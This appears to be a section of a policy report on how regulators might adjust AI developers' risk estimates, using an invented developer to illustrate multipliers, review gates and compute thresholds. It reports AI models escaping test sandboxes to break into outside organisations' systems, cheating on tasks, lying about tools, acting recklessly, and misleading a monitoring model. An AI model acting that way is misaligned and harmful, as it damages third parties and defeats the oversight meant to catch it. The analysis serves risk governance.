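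| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each way of treating the cheating attempts has some merit. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, and leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

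The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. A regulator who had multiplied a base estimate of 11.3 hours by ten would still have reached less than half of 270 hours. By comparison, the two official totals for Edinburgh's tram differ by 8%. The EU's Code of Practice makes developers predict when their models will reach higher tiers of ability, and the AI Office would have to score those predictions against measurements like METR's.

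### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in another test. The model had deliberately been given internet access in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

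These real outcomes can be compared with what Anthropic had written about the same models. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. An early version of that model had already broken into outside systems in January, but nobody knew until August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, also put the risk from misalignment at "very low".

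Both assessments had described milder behaviour of the same kind. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a warning that Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, and the June document noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic had identified the type of behaviour but not how severe it could become, and wrote in September that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

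The break-ins don't prove that "very low" was wrong, because the rating was about catastrophic harm and no catastrophe followed. Anthropic still raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and attributed the change to greater uncertainty.

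Nobody can calculate the size of Anthropic's revision from "very low" to "low" because the terms had no numbers attached. If "very low" had meant a risk of 1 in 10,000 and "low" had meant 1 in 1,000, Anthropic would have recorded a tenfold correction to its own estimate within about two months. A regulator could have collected such corrections from every developer.

Finding the outcomes also took a lot of work. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

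Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the events. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because one model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It had also re-run the model that had stopped, starting from various points in the transcript, and the model continued the attack on most attempts, so the original stop may have been luck.

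It isn't clear how to calculate a rate from these incidents. The first three involved 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. A regulator can't use either set of results to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because most of the 141,006 runs never presented the same temptation and the simulation used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct.

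### How far test scores can mislead

Poor elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. The company found that earlier runs had used a mixture of processors, so it repeated the test on standardized hardware. Seven of the eight models for which Anthropic gives both old and new scores did better the second time, by as much as 59%.

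A model's score depends on its effort as well as its equipment. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a speed-up of 33 times on the repeated test, compared with 51 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It typically stopped after one round of improvements and treated the result as good enough, although its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best. The average therefore understates what a determined user might get out of it. These gaps are all smaller than a factor of two, so a modest adjustment factor could cover them. However, they come from a test that the models were already doing well on, and multiplying a score of zero by an adjustment factor would still give zero.

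Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations simulated by replaying real ones. Replaying real conversations therefore seems to avoid most of the problem.

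If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test makes the risk look too low. But the 2026 incidents suggest that tests can also make the risk look too high. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its written reasoning treated something about the situation as fake, usually the whole environment. That assumption was correct in those runs, so the model might have behaved better in a situation it believed was real. In the actual incident, its reasoning made the same assumption incorrectly. A regulator needs to know which of these effects is larger to choose an adjustment factor for evaluation awareness.

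### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that frontier models had run for a combined 20 years without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* per model per year, the chance of *n* clean model-years is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A clean record excludes a value of *p* with 95% confidence only if the chance of such a record at that value is 5% or less. Twenty clean model-years therefore exclude only values of about 14% or more. For small risks, dividing 3 by the number of clean model-years gives approximately the lowest value that can be excluded.

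| Yearly risk to exclude | Clean model-years needed |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If 50 frontier models were in use at any time, it would take 600 clean years to support a claim that the annual risk per model is 1 in 10,000. Twenty clean model-years would be consistent with that claim, but also with a risk more than a thousand times higher. They would barely distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, since a clean record is 99.8% likely under the first and 98% likely under the second. A bank, by contrast, gets about 250 results a year to test its model against.

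The calculation generously assumes that every model-year carries the same risk and that the years are independent. Developers replace their models every few months, and a year of use by a few researchers is not equivalent to a year of use by millions of people.

The same arithmetic applies to counts of replies instead of years, though the numbers are much larger. Finding no instance of a behaviour in 700,000 replies excludes only rates above about 1 in 230,000, which is close to the limit of 1 in 200,000 that OpenAI gives for its simulations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

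### Is there a reference class for an AI catastrophe?

A forecaster with no direct outcomes to count could estimate a risk from the rate of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no events are similar enough to human extinction from AI. They contrast AI with asteroids, for which astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to calculate how often a large one should occur. No comparable theory connects small AI accidents to human extinction.

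Only personal judgement remains, and it varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Even after participants spent months trying to persuade each other, the higher estimates among the experts were at least 100 times the lower ones among the forecasters.

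Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the first was better. That number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. But those questions would be about subjects other than AI, and skill at predicting rare political events, for example, might not carry over to AI.

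Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, had already collected six candidate classes in 2023. He was estimating the risk from AI systems with superhuman general abilities, and he weighted several measures within each class:

| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted average over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% |
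| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 20% (not a risk of extinction) |

He concluded that a reasonable starting estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2070 lies anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The choice of reference class matters far more here than for British bridges. The first class in the table gives a figure more than 1,000 times that of the fifth, while switching from local to international bridge data roughly halves the average overrun.

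Some of the figures also depend heavily on how one counts. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate for inventions comes from a statistical starting assumption and the number of inventions on the list. Under that assumption, a list of 7 inventions implies a risk of about 6% for the next one, and a list of 80 implies about 0.6%. Listing nuclear weapons and nuclear power separately therefore lowers the estimate.

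Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and offers the classes as a starting point for argument. They are useful for that because readers can ask anyone who gives a very high or very low figure which comparison it depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of the classes justifies a particular number. Their advice that governments should therefore reject restrictions on AI development is less convincing. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show it is small, and they offer no better evidence in the essay for their claim that restrictions would probably increase it.

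To set an adjustment factor, a regulator needs a set of past risk estimates and their errors, rather than a set of past disasters. For AI, the relevant estimates would be those of severe risks in new technologies, such as the nuclear and Space Shuttle assessments that turned out to be several times too low. There are very few of these, and the technologies have little in common with AI, but they at least show how far such estimates have been off.

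### How AI compares with roads and railways

| | Roads and railways | Common AI misbehaviour | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outturns | Final cost known once the project is built | Rates known within weeks, if a grader can recognise the behaviour | No agreed case |
| Sample size | 977 roads and 355 railways in Britain's 2020 update | 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from three OpenAI releases | None |
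| Stability over time | Errors similar enough to pool over decades | Rates can change severalfold between models | Unknown |
| Direction of error | Estimates mostly too low | For GPT-5.4, 12 too low and 7 too high | Unknown |
| Reaction to tests | Promoters can shade their figures | Small when the test replays real conversations | A capable model might hide what it can do |
| Shared failures | Some, such as a rise in construction prices | All users of a model share its faults | One fault could affect every copy |

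Even where there are plenty of outcomes to check against, the rates of bad behaviour can change. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 had. GPT-5.1 produced extremist content about 18 times as often as GPT-5, although the behaviour was very rare in both. Rates also changed while a single model was in use, so a forecast that was right in the first month could be wrong by the third. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more during a model's use than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's changes to its models' instructions may explain some of the variation during use.

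Systems that can fail from the same cause provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests. Denmark can pool its railway reserves because an overrun on one railway is a poor predictor of an overrun on the next. If ten companies build products on the same model, ten years of combined use don't count as ten independent trials, because a hidden fault in the model would be in all the products. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

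A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts, would have caught the Mythos 5 break-in. It found that the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Suppose a developer claims that a model has a 1% chance of attempting something disastrous and that its monitor misses 1% of attempts. If these failures are independent, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000. If whatever misleads the model always misleads the monitor too, the risk is 1 in 100.

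## Writing the two requirements for AI: a worked example

A rule for AI has to allow for both ordinary optimism and mistakes in a developer's reasoning, such as overlooking a fault that the model and its monitor share.

Larkmoor, an invented developer, has a new model to release and claims that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The regulator's limit is 1 in 1,000, so at face value Larkmoor passes easily. These and all other figures for Larkmoor and its regulator are illustrative. A real limit might be much stricter, since Buhl and colleagues used 1 in 10 million in their example.

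### The chance that the argument is wrong

Experts who calculate a small risk are giving the chance of disaster if their own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that it isn't:

overall risk = (claimed risk × chance the argument is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Larkmoor's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe if it does. The table compares Larkmoor's claim with a much bolder one.

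| Claimed risk | Part from a sound argument | Part from a flawed argument | Overall risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | about 6 in 10,000 | about 6 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | about 5 in 10,000 | about 500 times |

No single multiplier suits both claims. A factor of 6 would leave the bolder claim more than 80 times too low, and a factor of 500 would raise Larkmoor's claim to 5%, which is 50 times the limit. The part of the risk that comes from a flawed argument is the same size whatever the developer claims, so claiming a lower risk soon stops reducing the total.

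*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a bolder claim by Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. He spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Multiplying 10⁻⁴⁰ by a million gives only 10⁻³⁴. The article concludes that the upper bound on the collider's risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

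Is 5% a fair figure for that chance? Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get. They treat this as a lower bound, because a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They also examine an earlier collider's safety argument, which used about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody knew that when the collider started up.

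For AI, assuming only 5% uncertainty may be optimistic. Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could reach 95% confidence even in a seven-part fragment of a safety case.

The 1% is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult part of the formula to estimate, and it can decide whether Larkmoor passes. If the risk from a flawed argument were 10% instead of 1%, Larkmoor's overall risk would be about 5 in 1,000, five times the limit. With the 5% unchanged, Larkmoor passes only if the risk from a flawed argument is below about 1.8%. The regulator should therefore set this figure itself, based on how much damage a type of system could do if every reassurance about it were wrong.

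A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than claimed, but when the claimed risk is already tiny, almost any other value is higher.

### Four ways to set the factor

The regulator could write the adjustment in at least four ways. The table applies an illustrative version of each to both claims. The last row gives the flawed-argument formula for comparison.

| Design | Illustrative rule | Claim of 1 in 10,000 becomes | Claim of 1 in 1,000,000 becomes |
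|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | Multiply by 10 | 10 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| Minimum figure | Nothing counts as less than 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Updated from past errors | Multiply by 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.03 in 10,000 |
| Tied to named weaknesses | Multiply by 2 and by 3 | 6 in 10,000 | 0.06 in 10,000 |
| Flawed-argument formula | 5% chance of a flaw, 1% risk if flawed | 6 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

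A fixed multiplier is the simplest to enforce. For a yes-or-no decision, though, multiplying every claim by ten has the same effect as cutting the limit to 1 in 10,000. Using a multiplier does separate how much risk the public should accept from how far to distrust developers' estimates. Larkmoor's adjusted estimate exactly equals the limit, while a rival that claims a much lower risk, perhaps with a worse argument, passes easily.

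A minimum figure deals with the bold claim, but a minimum below the limit, as here, can never block a model on its own, and one above the limit blocks every model. The minimum matters when the regulator adds risks together. If the limit covered all of a developer's models combined, a third model counted at the minimum of 5 in 10,000 would exceed it, however small a risk the developer claimed.

Larkmoor also gets no credit for making a model safer once its claim is below the minimum figure. A report for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, addressed a related problem with software. It called for guidance on realistic software failure rates so that software failures "do not artificially dominate results". When one assumed number dominates a total, improvements elsewhere hardly change that total.

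To update a factor from past errors, the regulator needs outcomes it can count. Suppose Larkmoor lodges 40 forecasts before each release, such as how often users will get past a filter. A few months later, 32 of the outcomes are no more than three times their forecasts, so the P80 factor is three. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check, comparing an estimate's predictions about smaller, more common accidents with what happened. Basel's rule for banks works on the same principle. But the regulator would be guessing that Larkmoor's errors about filters resemble its errors about catastrophes. Larkmoor could also halve the factor to 1.5 by doubling all 40 forecasts, so the regulator would have to penalise forecasts that are too high as well as those that are too low.

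The last design ties the factor to faults that reviewers can identify. Larkmoor's factor doubles because its tests had a smaller budget than likely attackers would have, and triples because the model can recognise tests. Larkmoor has a reason to fix these faults, since each repair lowers the factor. But the factor is still a multiplier, so it has little effect on the bold claim.

### Combining them

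The regulator can get round this by using the named weaknesses to set the chance that the argument is flawed, and then applying the formula. An illustrative schedule might look like this:

| Weakness still open | Added to the chance of a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| None known (applies to every argument) | 1 percentage point |
| The model can tell tests from real use | 2 points |
| The tests had a smaller budget than likely attackers | 1 point |
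| No outsider has attacked the final safeguards | 1 point |
| Nobody has tested the monitoring on real work | 5 points |

If Larkmoor has tested its monitoring but done nothing about the others, its total is 5%, and its claim becomes about 6 in 10,000. It would fail if the total were above about 9%. These points are for weak evidence. If reviewers find a broken step, like the one in DeepMind's safety case, they should send the argument back instead of adding points.

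The regulator would have to guess the points at first, but it could correct them without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose it has a second team re-examine 40 safety cases that each scored 5%, and the team finds serious flaws in six, or 15%. The points were therefore too low. Even 15% would be a lower bound, because the second team can miss flaws too.

Larkmoor could also reduce its total by adding a second argument. The first might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and the second that the safeguards would hold even if the model had it. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed and they fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the overall risk falls to about 1.2 in 10,000. But if half of each 5% comes from a flaw the two arguments share, the risk falls only to about 3.5 in 10,000.

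The Large Hadron Collider's defenders layered their arguments this way. They said that any black holes it made would decay at once, that any which didn't decay could not lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects something similar for computer-based safety systems. Its guidance describes the technology as too complex for traditional reliability assessment and sets out a "multi-legged procedure" for justifying it.

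The combined rule can favour a weaker claim with better evidence over a stronger one. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a very strong claim that deserves less confidence and a weaker claim that deserves more. Under the formula, a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 with an 8% chance of a flaw counts as about 8 in 10,000, while a claim of 1 in 10,000 with a 2% chance of a flaw counts as about 3 in 10,000. Any fixed multiplier would instead favour the claim of 1 in 1,000,000.

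### Dividing the estimate in advance

Now suppose that Larkmoor's staff privately think the risk is 1 in 1,000. With a fixed multiplier of ten, an honest report would put it at ten times the limit. The company can avoid that by taking the more hopeful end of the range at each step:

| Step in the estimate | Honest figure | Shaded figure |
|---|---|---|
| A capable attacker tries during the year | 40% | 23% |
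| The attacker gets past the safeguards | 25% | 14% |
| The model supplies the missing expertise | 20% | 11% |
| The attack then causes a catastrophe | 5% | 2.8% |
| Combined risk | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

None of the shaded figures looks absurd. After the factor of ten, Larkmoor is back at roughly 1 in 1,000 and just passes.

The combined formula makes extreme shading pointless, because there is little to gain below about 5 in 10,000, but it does not stop moderate shading near the limit. Larkmoor's honest figure would come out at 1.45 in 1,000 and fail, but lowering each step by about 15% would make it pass. Near the limit, the formula is easier to cheat than the multiplier. Keeping the factor secret wouldn't help much, since developers would guess it and shade accordingly.

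Larkmoor could also divide the risk into pieces, so the limit has to apply to the total. If it reported cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage separately, at 4 in 10,000 each after adjustment, each would be under the limit even though the total was 12 in 10,000.

The best protection is a second estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest that a "blue" team assess the risk while a "red" team tries to demonstrate it, and that the teams then criticise each other in repeated rounds. A regulator could have outside reviewers fill in the four steps before they see Larkmoor's figures. If the two estimates differed by more than a set amount, the higher one would stand until evidence resolved the difference. The reviewers could also ask Larkmoor's engineers for their own numbers, as Feynman did with NASA's engineers.

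### Where the gates go

Anthropic's chief executive has called for something close to staged review. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts, including risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. According to 每经网's *Anthropic CEO提出AI立法五项原则，称已推迟下一代模型训练至少六周* (2026), he wants government bodies or authorised third parties to assess frontier models, and governments to be able to block training or deployment when a developer falls short. Such a law may have better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coolly. The AI accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

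One way to place the gates for Larkmoor would be:

| Gate | Evidence due | Reviewer | Time limit | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Forecast of the model's abilities, draft safety case, plan to prevent theft, conditions for pausing | Regulator's staff | 15 working days; silence means go | Regulator can delay the run |
| Before internal use | Tests for sabotage and automated research, attacks on the monitoring | Team already on site | 14 days, or up to 90 if the model could speed up AI research | Reviewers can hold it for two weeks; regulator can extend |
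| Before release | Full safety case, adjusted estimate, outsiders' attacks on the final safeguards | Outside team chosen by the regulator | 20 working days; silence means wait | Regulator can refuse release |
| After a major change | List of claims affected, repeats of the tests behind them | Release team plus one newcomer | 5 working days | Regulator can suspend the change |

Before training there is no model to test, so applying the numerical limit would be guesswork. Larkmoor instead submits its forecast and its draft risk estimate. If the estimate falls as release approaches, Larkmoor must explain what new evidence lowered it, which makes it easier to spot an estimate that has been shaded downward. Treating silence as approval is tolerable at this stage because the model must still pass two gates before public release.

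A delay at this point is feasible. Anthropic has pushed back pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company chose to delay, so this example doesn't show how a developer would respond to an order to delay.

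When Larkmoor wants its staff to start using the model, it has not yet tested its monitoring, so all the weaknesses in the schedule are still open. The chance of a flaw is 10% and the adjusted risk is about 11 in 10,000, so the reviewers hold the model back. After Larkmoor tests the monitoring, the adjusted risk drops to 6 in 10,000 and internal use begins. One of the time limits at this gate is 14 days, which is how long Anthropic now waits before it uses a newly trained model to improve future ones. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for models that could significantly improve the next generation.

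By the release gate, Larkmoor has rerun its tests with a bigger budget, and outsiders have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. This closes two weaknesses, so the chance of a flaw is 3% and the adjusted risk is about 4 in 10,000. The outsiders have to attack the same version that the public will get. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly do this with GPT-5.5.

Three months later, Larkmoor wants to let the model make payments and remember past sessions. The old tests didn't cover either ability, so three weaknesses reopen and the figure returns to 11 in 10,000. The regulator suspends the update and leaves the earlier version on sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they would add automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's settings. Without it, Larkmoor alone would decide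 whether a change was major.

Passing a gate should not protect Larkmoor from being sued. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports Amodei's view that complying with AI law should not shield a company from liability. If it did, Larkmoor would have little reason to fix a danger the reviewers missed.

### Which training runs count as large

Larkmoor trained its model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would have missed it at every gate.

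In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold, using fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June it has proposed 10²⁵, although it thinks the lower threshold might affect it more than its rivals because it trains more efficiently.

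"Most" allows exceptions, and one reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. The disclosure therefore shows that the threshold misses some strong models, but not that it misses the most dangerous ones.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover Larkmoor, but the new threshold would become too loose over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers needed only a third of the previous year's computing power to get the same ability. In about two years, a 10²⁵ threshold would be as loose as 10²⁶ is now. Developers could also stay under the threshold by training a model in two smaller runs, so the rule should count all the computing power behind a model, including that used for any earlier model it was built on.

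Computing power is still the best trigger for the first gate because Larkmoor knows it before training starts, while the alternatives can be measured only once a model exists. Kaplan discusses one alternative, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. But loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so a loss trigger could miss abilities that this training adds.

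Tests of ability are more direct, but they are getting less reliable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Another candidate is the share of a company's AI research done by AI, one of three measures that Anthropic has started to publish in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This share is worth watching at the internal-use gate, but each company would want to define it differently.

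Since each trigger misses something, any one of them should be enough to start a review. Larkmoor would face the first gate if it planned to use more than 10²⁵ operations or expected its model to match the strongest one on sale. It would face the later gates if tests showed a dangerous ability, however little computing power it had used. This would catch some harmless models, but a short screening could release them within days.

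### False precision

A minister might treat Larkmoor's "6 in 10,000" as a measurement, though it rests on two guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk managers often have only imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgement, and have to use them when they can't avoid a choice. The regulator has to either let Larkmoor release the model or stop it, and would still be relying on a guess if it didn't write down a number.

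That is a reason to use numbers, but not to trust them. The regulator should publish how far each guess can move before the decision changes. Larkmoor passes if the chance of a flaw is below 9%, or if the risk from a flawed argument is below 1.8%. The second margin is thin for a figure that nobody can measure, and a regulator might reasonably refuse the release for that reason alone.

Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. A claimed risk of one in a billion, which their method would raise to one in a million, still rises to about one in ten million. Even a reader who mostly rejects the method should therefore make a large adjustment to a claim of tiny risk.

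The formula would not forbid every system, even though any safety argument might be wrong, because the adjustment also depends on how dangerous the system would be if its argument were flawed. If Larkmoor made a simple translation tool with a one-in-a-million risk even when its safety argument was flawed, a 5% chance of a flaw would add only 1 in 20 million to the estimated risk.

### Candour

Larkmoor gets two extra points if it reports that its model recognises tests. A badly written rule would add none for a rival that never checked, and so would reward developers for not checking.

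The schedule avoids this by treating every listed weakness as open until the developer shows otherwise, so the rival gets the same two points. Unlisted weaknesses are harder to handle. The regulator could set a penalty of one point if the developer discloses the weakness and three if the reviewers find it first. Larkmoor would then do better to disclose a weakness whenever it thought the reviewers had more than a one in three chance of finding it. This works only if the reviewers have enough access to make discovery likely.

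The threat of lawsuits, however, discourages developers from writing down their doubts, which may become evidence for someone who later sues. Protecting developers from liability would encourage candour, but it would also weaken their reason to fix the problem. Courts could help by treating a doubt that the developer recorded and then dealt with as a sign of reasonable care. Developers also fear revealing secrets to competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's October assessment. Reviewers should be able to count evidence that they can't publish, because otherwise a developer would have to choose between keeping its secrets and getting a lower factor.

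### Reviews that become a formality

A review that takes too long will frustrate everyone involved until someone finds a way to approve models without proper scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

The time limits look feasible in principle. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so four people working full time could do the same amount of work in the 20 working days allowed before release. Reviewing twenty releases a year would take about 80 person-months, or seven full-time reviewers. Even if every gate took as much work, the regulator would need fewer than 30 reviewers, though finding that many good ones would be harder than paying them.

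A fast review can still be a formality, and so can one where reviewers have the power to refuse but never use it. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because reviewers may be timid or developers may prepare well. To find out which, the regulator could hide a few serious mistakes in an old safety case and give it to a review team as practice. If the team missed most of them, the regulator should raise the starting point of 1% for every case that team had passed.
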